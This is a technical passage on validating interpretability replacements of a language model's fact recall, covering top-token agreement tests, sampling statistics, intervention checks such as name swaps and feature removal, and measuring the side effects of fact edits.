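The simplest check is to compare the top token before and after the replacement for every fact on a list, without prompt-specific patches. The list should include rare facts and facts that the original gets wrong, because a faithful replacement should produce the same wrong tokens. If all 300 facts in a random sample agree, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of all such facts differ, which could still be 100 out of 10,000. An explanation that covers several layers also needs a test with all of them replaced at once. If each of 12 replacements changed the top token for an independently random 1% of the facts, only about 89% of the facts would keep the same top token.

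A replacement could pass this check by giving the right answers for the wrong reasons, so researchers also need to intervene. They can swap one name for another, or change Texas to California inside a vector, and see whether the original and the replacement change to the same new answer. Unfamiliar combinations such as Michael Duncan are especially useful because a replacement that only adds up contributions from the two names may give a confident answer where the original gives none. Removing features or weight components, alone or together, should also have the effect that the explanation predicts.

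When the aim is to remove or change one fact, the others need to be tested individually. The most informative ones to test are those that share a name or an answer with the target, and those that rarely appear in text. After Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit, the model kept at least 74% of its accuracy on general questions answered from memory, but lost more than three quarters of its accuracy on questions about chief executives.
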